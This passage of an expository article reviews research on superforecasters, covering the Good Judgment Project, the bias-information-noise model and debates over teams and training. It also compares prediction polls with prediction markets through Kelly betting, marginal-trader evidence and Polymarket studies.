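Actively open-minded thinking means looking for evidence against one's own view and taking it seriously. It was weakly linked to accuracy. The distinction between foxes and hedgehogs, which had separated good from bad experts in Tetlock's earlier study, was not a statistically significant predictor here, possibly because participants rated themselves on a single question. The participants were also unusually able, and differences within such a group can understate how much a quality matters in the general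 population.

How often people updated their forecasts was the best single predictor of accuracy, partly because someone who returns to a question can use news that a person who forecast only once has missed. The effect of updating disappeared when the researchers analysed only first forecasts, so frequent updaters gained their advantage by keeping their forecasts current. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question in the second season, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

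The 2015 analysis counted updates but did not measure their size. The advice to make many small changes comes from Tetlock's book, which also allows for occasional large ones when the news justifies them. Kokotajlo could find no data supporting the book's claim that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts becoming a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does.

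Intelligence mattered less as the tournament went on. The correlation between abstract reasoning and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, as one would expect if practice helped people catch up.

Test scores alone had a combined correlation of 0.31 with accuracy. Measures of updating and deliberation had a combined correlation of 0.54, and all the measures together reached 0.64. Watching people forecast is therefore more informative than testing them beforehand, but it takes months. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* offers a one-hour assessment as a faster alternative.

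### Bias, information and noise

Superforecasters might do better because they know more, because they avoid systematic mistakes, or because their judgements are less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a statistical model to separate these explanations.

They illustrate it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster predicts the chance of two heads. With no other knowledge, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This person's forecasts also swing between 50% and 0%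 and average 25%, but the swings are noise because they have nothing to do with the outcome.

For real events, the model imagines adding up all the evidence for and against, including evidence that has yet to appear. Call the total Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster sees part of the evidence, perhaps along with irrelevant material, and forms an impression Z. The three quantities are then:

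- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The covariance measures how closely the impression follows the true total. The scale of Z* is set so that information runs from 0, for knowing nothing, to 1, for knowing everything. The model assumes that forecasters don't notice their own bias and noise. They turn an impression into a probability as if it were sound, using

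p = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability between 0 and 1.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to yes-or-no questions that had been open for no more than 180 days, using forecasts from 30 days before the answer was known. To find out how much each of the three quantities contributed, they changed them one at a time from one group's values to the other's. The result depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged over all six orders. The table shows how much of the first group's expected Brier score each change removes.

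| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

About half of superforecasters' lead over untrained individuals comes from less noise, about a third from less bias, and about a sixth from better information. The bias was mostly a tendency to expect too much change. The project designed its training to correct biases, but the training worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

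The estimate for noise is the most secure. The model gives a probability of virtually 100% that superforecasters were less noisy than trained teams, but only 73% that they were less biased. "Noise" here includes ordinary overconfidence as well as inconsistency, because random error pushes forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. "Bias" refers only to estimates that are too high or too low on average. A person who learns to be less sure will therefore look less noisy.

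Superforecasters had more information than other forecasters, but discipline seems to have helped them more, contrary to the usual picture of them as people who spot clues that others miss. Averaging many forecasts cancels independent noise, so a large group of ordinary forecasters can reproduce part of a superforecaster's advantage. Averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares or supply information that nobody has.

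About ten days before a question was resolved, superforecasters began to give change too low a probability, and the model estimated more bias in their forecasts than in those of regular teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that competition was to blame. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on average, but a forecaster who badly wants to top the leaderboard may gamble. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score if the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case, but risks a rare large penalty.

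### Disputes over teams, question choice and timing

Superforecasters worked in elite teams and put in far more effort than others, so their results don't measure talent alone. In a discussion of technicalities in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), one contributor summarises forecaster David Manheim's view that superforecasting comes down to intelligence, open-mindedness and caring enough to try. That would make the skill less mysterious but still a lasting difference between people. The better response to the concern about teams is that skill also persisted among ordinary participants. The comparison of the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters left superforecasters out, and including them did not change the results.

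Participants also chose which questions to answer and when, so they could pick easy questions or wait until the answer was nearly obvious. Comparing people only with others who answered the same question largely corrects for picking easy questions. Superforecasters also had less room to be selective, since they answered an average of 95 of the second season's 114 questions, compared with 61 for members of regular teams.

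Timing is harder to rule out, because two people can answer the same question months apart. But superforecasters' scores were well ahead in the first week, when nobody had the benefit of waiting. In the 2014 paper, Mellers and colleagues also found that training and teamwork still improved accuracy after they adjusted for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates.

Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reached a different conclusion from the same tournament. They used item response theory, a family of methods for estimating ability from answers to different questions. Once they controlled for extraneous variables, the benefits of teams and training shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. They also found that traits connected with strategic answering could distinguish superforecasters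 from others, so it is hard to say why superforecasters scored better.

Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills that accurate forecasters need. This is worth taking seriously because, if teamwork leads people to revisit a question when news breaks, controlling for timing removes part of teamwork's effect. But a talent for picking easier questions doesn't help a government that needs an answer today to a question it has already chosen. Having everyone answer the same questions over the same period would settle much of the argument, and Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with the critics that would do this.

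For now, the estimated effects of teams and training are less certain than they appeared in the 2014 paper. The evidence that some people remain accurate is stronger, though good habits in choosing and timing forecasts may explain part of their lasting accuracy. Whether accuracy comes from those habits or from forecasting skill matters less to a trader in a market, who can choose which questions to trade on and when.

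### How far the skill reaches

Forecasters who did well on one kind of question about world affairs tended to do well on others. Mellers and colleagues found this when they sorted the questions by region, format and how long they stayed open, and a single underlying factor explained much of the pattern. IARPA had deliberately mixed the topics, from bond yields and Arctic sea ice to Ebola and the Syrian civil war, so the skill went beyond following one region's politics.

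Ungar and colleagues separate uncertainty that nobody can remove from uncertainty that comes from a particular person's ignorance. They give exchange rates as an example of the first, because an expert can hardly predict them better than an average reader of the *Wall Street Journal*. A rigged election in an obscure country is an example of the second, because somebody knows the result. Skilled forecasters should have more to gain on questions of the second kind, provided they can find the people or documents with the answer.

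The evidence that superforecasters beat specialists is weaker than is often assumed. A widely repeated claim is that they outperformed US intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by about 30%. According to technicalities and colleagues, this claim comes from a comparison between the analysts' own prediction market and the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts. The formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants as well as superforecasters, and its advantage came partly from how it combined them. A simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. The analysts also may not have been specialists in the questions they answered, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether specialists forecast better or worse than superforecasters.

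In the best study they reviewed, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. A crowd of forecasters outperformed a crowd of experts by about 3% in an unpublished extension of another study. The reviewers suspected that specialist knowledge would matter more in complex technical fields such as machine learning.

The short time horizon is a firmer limit on what the tournament shows. Questions in the first two seasons were open for between 2 and 418 days. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to a passage Kokotajlo quotes. That is impressive for forecasts within a year, but it isn't evidence about forecasts a decade ahead. Kokotajlo believes geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty.

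The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, later tested superforecasters on subjects further from ordinary politics. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists predicted developments in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate, some as far ahead as 2100. The institute found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two groups on the questions that had resolved by 2025.

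Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. A few AI questions are a small sample, and one unexpectedly fast trend can make several forecasts wrong at once. Still, superforecasters tend to start from how often things have changed in the past. That habit served them well on questions about governments and treaties, but it is a handicap when the pace of change is rising.

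## Three views on whether the findings carry over to markets

People who accept that some forecasters are reliably better than others still disagree about how to find and use them. But Tetlock and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, held similar views when they debated expert prediction in 2011. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) called for public tallies of pundits' accuracy, and in the discussion that followed they counted prediction markets among the most promising ways to improve forecasts. Hanson replied that betting is the simplest way to create a record that people respect, because both sides have to define their disagreement and the payoff shows who was right.

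The tournament's results sharpened the disagreement. Tetlock and his colleagues favour finding skilled people by scoring their stated probabilities, while Hanson and many other economists would leave that to the market. Recent finance research suggests a more sceptical view, that prices can be accurate even though profits are weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill.

### Scoring forecasts directly

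In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Tetlock describes a theory that markets should "always win" because they combine a crowd's knowledge most efficiently. According to his book *Superforecasting*, most economists would expect markets to "mop the floor" with teams of superforecasters. The blogger at Bayesian Investor, who quotes the passage, thinks the book overstates how surprising the teams' win was.

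Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, sets out the case for polls in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. He starts with the finding that accuracy is partly a skill. Once forecasters had a record of about twenty questions, the project could improve its combined forecasts by giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters. A record that short is not enough to rank two people with confidence, but it is useful for setting weights across hundreds.

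A market also gives some people more influence than others, but only through the money they have available to bet. A poll's formula can use signs of skill such as frequent updating, which the project's researchers could see while questions were still open. In a market, such habits don't affect a person's influence until they lead to profits.

Atanasov also doubts that people know when to bet heavily. Traders should do so only when they know more than the people on the other side, which is hard to judge. In the polls, people who considered themselves expert on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated their expertise lower. Atanasov later found that traders often misjudged when to make large or small bets, which could add noise to prices. Poll forecasters don't face this decision, because the formula determines how much each forecast counts.

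Market prices may also leave out some of what traders know. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs gave better forecasts than prices alone. If the prices had already reflected all the information in those beliefs, adding the beliefs should not have improved the forecasts.

The project's experiments support the claim that a poll can match or beat a market under some conditions. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that, among ordinary forecasters, team polls beat an order-book market only after a formula had weighted and adjusted the forecasts, and that a plain average did worse than the market. Among superforecasters, a team poll and a market with an automated market maker were statistically tied. Atanasov accepts that thousands of traders with real money at stake might do better than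 the project's hundreds of traders with play money.

Atanasov and colleagues conclude that managers should worry less about the system and more about who takes part. They recommend a small group of forecasters with proven records, in either a market or a poll. A small group can also keep secrets better. They quote Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who said the company dropped one prediction-market project because the most useful questions were so sensitive that anyone who saw the prices would have become an insider.

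Mellers and Tetlock have a financial interest in this advice because they founded Good Judgment Inc, which sells forecasts. A commenter pointed this out under *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson has interests too, because he invented the automated market maker, has tried to sell companies on internal prediction markets, and belonged to a rival team in the tournament.

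### Letting the market find skilled people

The economists' case goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered local knowledge better than any central planner could. Asterisk (2026) traces the idea from Hayek to a 2007 statement in which Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could substantially improve public and private decisions.

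On this view, nobody needs to identify the skilled forecasters in advance. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it, and the people with the best information have the most to gain from betting heavily. If they are right, they have more money to bet next time. People who keep losing leave or have less influence on prices.

Suppose Eve and Finn each have $1,000 to bet. Eve thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and Finn thinks 40%. If each bets the amount that would make their money grow fastest over many questions, the price settles at 60%, the average of their beliefs. If the event happens, Eve ends up with about $1,333 and Finn with about $667. Because Eve now has twice as much money as Finn, her opinion counts for more, and the same two opinions on the next question would produce a price of about 67%. The project's formula similarly gives more weight to people with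 better records.

However, if the event doesn't happen, Eve ends up with $500 and Finn with $1,500, even if Eve is the better forecaster. Influence comes to reflect skill only after many questions, and only if the winners keep their winnings in the market. Traders can also bring in money they earned elsewhere, which may have nothing to do with how well they forecast.

### The marginal trader in Iowa

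Economists also argue that a market can be accurate even if most of its traders are not. According to the marginal trader hypothesis, prices depend on a few active, relatively unbiased people who buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues ran a market at the University of Iowa on the 1988 US presidential election, the first of what became the Iowa Electronic Markets. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992), their paper on it, provides the classic evidence for the hypothesis.

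For legal reasons, only members of the university could take part. The 192 traders invested $4,967, or about $25 each. They could buy a set of shares for $2.50, with one share for each main candidate and one for the rest of the field, and trade the shares separately. After the election, each share paid $2.50 times the candidate's share of the popular vote. Prices therefore reflected each candidate's expected share of the vote rather than the probability of winning.

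On the eve of the election, market prices implied that George Bush would beat Michael Dukakis by 8.13 percentage points, counting only votes for those two. Bush won by 7.87. The final polls from six major organisations, adjusted in the same way, had put his lead between 4.17 and 11.58 points. The eve-of-election prices were more recent than the polls, but market prices on the days of those polls were also closer to the result than the polls were.

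The market was this accurate even though many of its traders were biased. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis supporters thought Dukakis had done better than Bush, compared with 22% of Bush supporters. The traders also bet in line with such opinions. On an average day, 62% of the Bush supporters who were trading bought more Bush shares than they sold, compared with 31% of the Dukakis supporters.

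Forsythe and colleagues considered three explanations for the market's success. They thought luck was unlikely, because six of the seven election markets they ran next also forecast well, and the exception had attracted little trading. They also doubted that the biases of the two camps had cancelled out, because Bush's supporters held too little of the market's wealth by election day to account for his winning margin. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) also see no clear reason why opposing biases should cancel out.

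That left the marginal traders, who could keep the price near its proper level if they had a realistic view of the race. They could buy Dukakis shares from Bush supporters who underrated Dukakis's chances and sell them to Dukakis supporters who overrated them. The researchers counted someone as a marginal trader if, on at least three days in the last three weeks of the campaign, that person either ended the day with an offer within two cents of the last price or had posted an offer that someone else accepted.

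| | Marginal traders | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22 | 170 |
| Average investment | $56 | $21 |
| Median rate of return | 9.6% | 0% |
| Bought more of their preferred candidate's shares | No significant tendency | Yes |

The 22 marginal traders had invested only about a quarter of the money in the market. They also seemed to know when news mattered. On 52 of 64 days without major news, they tended to sell Bush shares when the price rose and buy them when it fell. On three of the four days with unusually large price changes, they traded in the direction of the change.

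The study is good evidence that a market can be accurate when many of its traders are biased, but weaker evidence that the marginal traders were better forecasters. Forsythe and colleagues selected people whose offers were close to a price that turned out to be accurate, so it isn't surprising that they looked unbiased. Anyone who leaves offers in an order book will also tend to sell as the price rises and buy as it falls, whatever they think of the news. Some of the marginal traders' profit may have been payment for offering to trade, as a market maker's is. The researchers did not score the traders' own forecasts or check whether the same people did well in the next election.

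The hypothesis also requires that unbiased traders have enough money to correct the price. Rothschild and Sethi point out that the more the public trusts a market, the more a rich partisan gains by manipulating it, perhaps to keep up donations or morale. Such a person may be willing to lose money. Marginal traders could profit by betting against the manipulator, but only if they can afford to keep doing so.

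### Methods, forums and certified elites

Hanson agrees with Tetlock that people differ greatly in forecasting ability. He reports in Overcoming Bias' *Wanted* that his team in the IARPA tournament got most of its value from a few dozen of its thousands of participants. But he disagrees with Tetlock about who should decide which people to listen to.

In *Forum = Meta-Method* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguishes a method, which is a way of doing something, from a forum, which is a way of choosing who decides how to do it. A recipe is a method of cooking a meal, while competition between restaurants is a forum that rewards good cooks, whatever recipes they use. Averaging opinions and running a statistical model are methods of forecasting. Hanson sees a prediction market as a forum where people who believe in a method can trade on its forecasts and lose money if the method is no good.

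On Overcoming Bias, Hanson applied the distinction to a contest in which *New Scientist* asked four teams to predict its sales. One entry, a prediction market of about 25 of the magazine's staff, did poorly. Hanson said he would not have expected much from 25 distracted employees. He also obtained the forecasts of four contestants and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between them. He thought it would have been better to show traders the forecasts from all the methods and let them bet on how much to trust each one.

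The same objection applies to the Good Judgment Project's experiments. The project assigned people to its markets, so nobody could join because they had a better method. Traders also couldn't profit from the project's own poll forecasts. Hanson argues that if a weighted poll is more accurate than a market price, the poll's owners should trade on it until the price is just as accurate.

This answer is hard to test because defenders of a market that forecasts badly can always reply that the right experts had too little reason to enter. An article in *Asterisk* partially tests it with data from Kalshi and Polymarket, where there is now plenty of money to attract experts. Markets with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, but there was no statistically significant relationship among shorter ones. The article's author, who runs a company that provides AI forecasts,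 suggests that the busiest markets may attract less informed traders at first and that experts take time to arrive.

A weighted poll is also a forum in Hanson's sense, because its formula decides whose opinion counts, but somebody has to design the formula and choose the elite. Hanson accepts that this can work for a manager who has more than a thousand forecasters, years of results and a trusted subordinate to run the selection. He is more interested in public institutions such as courts, governments and science, where people don't trust one another's motives.

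Hanson explains his concern by imagining the superforecaster approach applied to the stock market. Aspiring speculators would compete with fake trades, and only the top 2% could then trade in the real market. He thinks prices might well become more accurate, but sees several problems. Today's successful speculators earn most of their profits from less skilled ones, so an elite-only market would offer smaller rewards for good information unless somebody subsidised it. Contestants might also pay for winning trades. Above all, the organisation that certified the elite would face pressure to favour some groups and protect insiders.

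For now, he recommends letting as many people as possible, "even foreigners", trade in markets that serve public institutions. This is an argument about whom to trust with power, so evidence that elite crowds are more accurate doesn't refute it. The argument also doesn't help a government agency decide how to combine forecasts from its own analysts, whose access it already controls.

### Accurate prices, uninformative profits

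A market can set accurate prices without paying people for forecasting skill. According to the marginal trader hypothesis, a few informed traders are enough to keep a price accurate. If that is right, most of the other traders, including many who make money, may add nothing to its accuracy.

On this view, people can also profit without being good at estimating probabilities. Market makers earn the spread. Another trader may see "yes" at 47 cents and "no" at 50 cents, buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Someone who reads an announcement a few seconds before everyone else can pay 40 cents for a contract that will soon cost 90, even though the right forecast is obvious to anyone who has read the news. An official who knows a decision before the public does can profit without using any judgement.

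Luck also matters more when there are many traders. If 1.7 million people each made ten even-money bets by tossing a coin, about 1,660 of them would win all ten and look impressive on a leaderboard. A forecaster's Brier score on a single question can't be worse than 2, but one large bet can account for most of a trader's lifetime profit or loss, as Atanasov and colleagues note.

Much of the recent evidence comes from Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, who studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. One of them writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the markets' accuracy comes from an "informed minority, not the crowd". The researchers class about 3% of accounts as skilled, and these tend to react first to new information, according to The Jerusalem Post. Skilled traders and market makers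 together take just over 30% of the profits, and other accounts take the rest.

LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of the traders these researchers class as skilled remain so in new data. This partly supports Hanson, and the researchers do not claim that markets fail to reward skill. But their test measures whether people trade in the right direction more often than chance would explain. A person could pass it through good judgement, fast reactions or inside knowledge, and of these Tetlock measured only good judgement.

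The same team has evidence that prices are accurate. One day before companies announced earnings, markets correctly forecast 78% of outcomes, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, note that analysts update their forecasts infrequently and can have conflicts of interest. Some of the markets' lead may therefore come from fresher information, and analysts are easier to beat than superforecasters.

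Hanson could accept most of this, because he wants markets to give influence to whoever tends to be right, and a fast or well-connected trader can improve a price as much as a thoughtful one. The problem is greater for an employer recruiting forecasters from a list of top traders, or for a government that needs a forecast months before there is any news to react to.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions.

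| Question | Tetlock, Mellers and Atanasov | Hanson and many economists | Sceptics about profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does profit pay for? | Forecasting skill, mixed with bet sizing and luck | Knowing something the price does not yet reflect | Often luck, speed, offering to trade or private information |
| Which system forecasts better with the same people? | A well-weighted poll does at least as well as a market | A market, especially if anyone with a better method can join | Either can do well if a few participants are informed |
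| Do earnings pick out good forecasters? | Yes, but less reliably than accuracy scores | Yes, over enough trades | Not without evidence of how people earned them |
| Who profits when the money is real? | Play-money experiments can't show this | Mostly people with better information or methods | A small informed group, market makers and many lucky traders |
| How do prices compare with the best forecasters now? | Elite teams should match or beat them | The best forecasters should trade until prices catch up | Accurate prices would not show that forecasters are well paid |

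No single kind of study can answer all five questions. The Good Judgment Project could assign similar people to polls and markets, but its traders had only play money. Polymarket's records show how people trade with real money, but not the probabilities they had in mind. The standard for the best forecasts is also changing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI forecasters are nearly as accurate as the top humans and are improving rapidly.

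## What a scoring rule rewards and what a market rewards

A proper scoring rule rewards people for stating probabilities close to the truth, while a market rewards them for disagreeing with the price when it is wrong. A good forecaster may therefore earn nothing in a market when prices are already accurate, but may profit steadily from questions that bring poor Brier scores.

### Being right and beating the price

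Suppose three people can buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Gita forecasts one event, and Hugh and Ivy forecast another. Gita and Hugh know the true chances, while Ivy is badly overconfident.

| | Gita | Hugh | Ivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Forecast | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Price | $0.90 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Expected Brier score of the forecast | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.545 |
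| Expected Brier score of the price | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Expected gain per contract | $0 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

Gita has the best score, but a contract worth 90 cents costs her 90 cents, so she gains nothing by trading. Hugh's score is much worse, but only because his event is harder to predict. He still gains 10 cents a contract because the price is too low.

Scoring people relative to the price would make the scoring rule's rewards more like the market's. Hugh's expected score is 0.02 better than the price's, and Gita's is no better than the price's. But Ivy's forecast is less accurate than the price, and her expected gain per contract is still the same as Hugh's, because a small bet makes money on average for anyone on the right side of the price, however far off their probability is.

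Markets also reward people for being early. If someone else has already pushed the price to 70 cents, Hugh's forecast gets the same Brier score as before but earns him nothing. And traders can sell before the question resolves. Someone who buys at 60 cents and sells at 70 makes 10 cents whether or not the event happens, so people can profit by predicting what other traders will do.

### How much to bet

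A trader who has found a wrong price still has to decide how much to stake. Staking everything gives the highest expected profit, about 17% a bet for Hugh, but he would have only a 3% chance of having any money left after ten bets. The standard alternative is John Kelly's 1956 rule, which is to stake the amount that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets.

Let q be the true chance, m the price and f the fraction of wealth staked. A win multiplies the trader's wealth by 1 + f(1 − m)/m, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because gains and losses compound, Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of the multiplier:

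q ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (q − m)/(1 − m). For Hugh this is 0.10/0.40, or a quarter of his money. At this stake the multipliers simplify to q/m for a win and (1 − q)/(1 − m) for a loss, so the growth per bet is

q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

Hugh's wealth rises by a sixth when he wins and falls by a quarter when he loses. His growth is 0.7 × ln(1.167) + 0.3 × ln(0.75), which is about 0.0216, or 2.2% a bet. He typically needs about 32 bets to double his money (ln 2 / 0.0216).

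| True chance | Price paid | Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.90 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 70% | $0.60 | 25% | 2.2% | 32 |
| 52% | $0.50 | 4% | 0.08% | 870 |

Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the true chance and the price. A trader who correctly sees a gap of two percentage points therefore earns far less than a fifth of what Hugh earns.

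Kelly's rule also makes accuracy matter, because the growth formula equals the trader's expected logarithmic score minus the price's. The formula also works for mistaken beliefs if the trader's own probability replaces q inside the logarithms. Ivy, who believes 95%, would stake 87.5% of her money each time, and her wealth would shrink by about 26% a bet.

An accurate forecaster can also lose money by betting too much. If Hugh staked half his money instead of a quarter, his wealth would shrink by about 0.7% a bet, even though his probabilities were perfect.

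Many bettors deliberately stake less than the full Kelly amount. If Hugh staked half of it, he would keep about three-quarters of his growth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that staking half is equivalent to moving one's belief halfway to the price and then staking the full amount. Hugh would bet as if the chance were 65%. Giving some weight to other people's opinions is usually sensible. In one online contest the paper mentions, the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

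### Wealth as a weight

In the previous section, the price settled at the average of Eve's and Finn's beliefs because both were following Kelly's rule. When Kelly bettors have different amounts of money, the average is weighted by wealth. At price m, a trader with wealth W and belief p wants to hold W(p − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. Demand is proportional to wealth and to the difference between belief and price, so buying and selling balance when the price equals the weighted average.

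Suppose Jo and Kim have $100 each. Jo believes an event has an 80% chance and Kim believes 50%, so the price is 65%. Jo stakes $42.86 on "yes" at 65 cents, and Kim stakes $23.08 on "no" at 35 cents. Each gets about 66 contracts, so their bets match.

| | Jo (80%) | Kim (50%) | Price if they hold the same beliefs next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | $100 | $100 | 65% |
| After a "yes" | $123 | $77 | 68% |
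| After a "no" | $57 | $143 | 59% |

These transfers follow Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose an observer initially thinks Jo and Kim are equally likely to have the right model. After a "yes", the observer should put the chance that Jo is right at 0.5 × 0.80/0.65, or about 62%, which is also Jo's new share of the money.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market in which 100 Kelly bettors bet 150 times on an event with a 50% chance. Each bettor had a fixed belief about that chance, and the beliefs were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far. Since the beliefs were fixed, the price changed only because money moved from less accurate traders to more accurate ones.

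They also proved that, over any series of questions, such a market's total logarithmic score is worse than its best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With 1,000 traders who start with equal wealth, the limit is 6.9, which equals the penalty for giving a probability of 0.1% to a single event that then happens. The limit does not grow with the number of questions.

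This is a strong guarantee, but it can take a long time to help. Suppose Hugh starts with a thousandth of the money, everyone else puts the probability at 60% on every question, and he correctly puts it at 70%. He would typically need about 320 questions to win half the money. The Good Judgment Project closed 199 questions in its first two seasons, so at that pace he would need more than three seasons.

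The guarantee also compares the price only with the best individual, whose forecasts may be worse than the group's average forecast. If the true chance in Jo and Kim's market is always 65%, their first price is right. But Kim's 50% has a slightly better expected logarithmic score than Jo's 80%, so after thousands of questions Kim would probably have nearly all the money and the price would be close to 50%. A poll that kept giving them equal weight would still forecast 65%.

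### What slows the selection

In the model, the market charges no fees, no money enters or leaves, and traders can bet as much as they like at the current price. Real markets can depart from each of these assumptions, which usually weakens the link between skill and influence.

Fees hurt traders with small advantages most. A fee of 1 cent a contract raises the price Hugh pays to 61 cents, so he needs about 39 bets to double his money instead of 32. The trader with a two-point advantage now needs about 3,500 bets instead of 870. At a fee of 2 cents, that trader would have no reason to trade, so small errors in the price can last indefinitely.

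Betting limits stop wealth from compounding. With $10,000, Hugh would want to stake $2,500. If the limit is $100, he expects to gain about $17 a question, and he would still expect $17 if he had $20,000. He also has no more influence under the limit than a poor forecaster who bets the maximum.

Traders who win gain more influence over the market price, but deposits and withdrawals can undo this. If Kim tops up her account to $100 after losing and Jo withdraws the $23 she won, the next price will again be 65%.

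Questions that take a long time to resolve tie up traders' money. A growth rate of 2.2% per bet is excellent if each bet lasts a week but poor if it lasts a year. If savings accounts pay 4% and the market pays no interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 96 cents today. Nobody has a financial reason to buy it at 97 cents, so the price can stay below $1 even when everyone knows the answer. Traders can hold several bets at once, but each one uses money they could have staked elsewhere.

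Selection can also favour worse forecasters. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that if only some traders follow Kelly's rule, one who does may accumulate money despite having a worse forecasting record than the others. Hugh would lose influence despite his perfect forecasts if he kept staking half his wealth.

### Is the price an average belief?

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), the economist Charles Manski questioned whether a price should be read as the traders' average belief. He assumed that traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected profit. Such traders stake their whole budget whenever their belief differs from the price, even slightly.

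At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys about three "yes" contracts but only one and a half "no" contracts. The number of "yes" and "no" contracts must be equal, so there must be twice as much money on "no" as on "yes". About a third of the money therefore belongs to people who think the chance is above 33%, and the rest to people who think it is below. In general, the price equals the share of the money that belongs to people whose belief is above the price.

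The average belief can therefore be far from the price. At a price of 60 cents, 60% of the money may belong to people who think the chance is just above 60%, and the rest to people who think the event is impossible, for an average of about 36%. Or the 60% may belong to people who are certain of the event, and the rest to people who put the chance just under 60%, for an average of about 84%. At a price of m, the average belief weighted by budget can be anywhere between m² and 2m − m². If Jo and Kim bet in this way, the price would be 50% instead of 65%.

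In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) reply that this is the worst case. People who dislike risk stake only part of their money, and they stake more the further the price is from their own estimate. If traders follow Kelly's rule, the price exactly equals the weighted average of their beliefs, as Steven Gjerstad found independently. With other common attitudes to risk, and beliefs spanning ten percentage points, the price was typically within about a point of the average. The gap grows when beliefs are more spread out or when the price is close to $0 or $1.

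They also had data on people's beliefs on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush winning cost 55 cents and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. If traders' beliefs resembled the public's, these figures implied that people on average put his chances at between 54% and 59%, depending on the assumptions about risk and the spread of opinion.

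In a larger test, Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared 1.4 million probabilities from an American football forecasting contest with market prices for the same games. Prices were close to the average forecast, but where they differed, prices were further from 50%. This is consistent with traders being more cautious than Kelly bettors, because cautious traders bet heavily only when they disagree strongly with the price.

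These results make Manski's extreme cases unlikely in practice, but he is still right that the price depends on people's budgets and attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs. It also depends on their existing bets. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that the simple wealth-weighted average needs a correction once traders already hold contracts. People who do not trade have no weight in the price, and *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that traders differ greatly from voters in general on every characteristic it examines.

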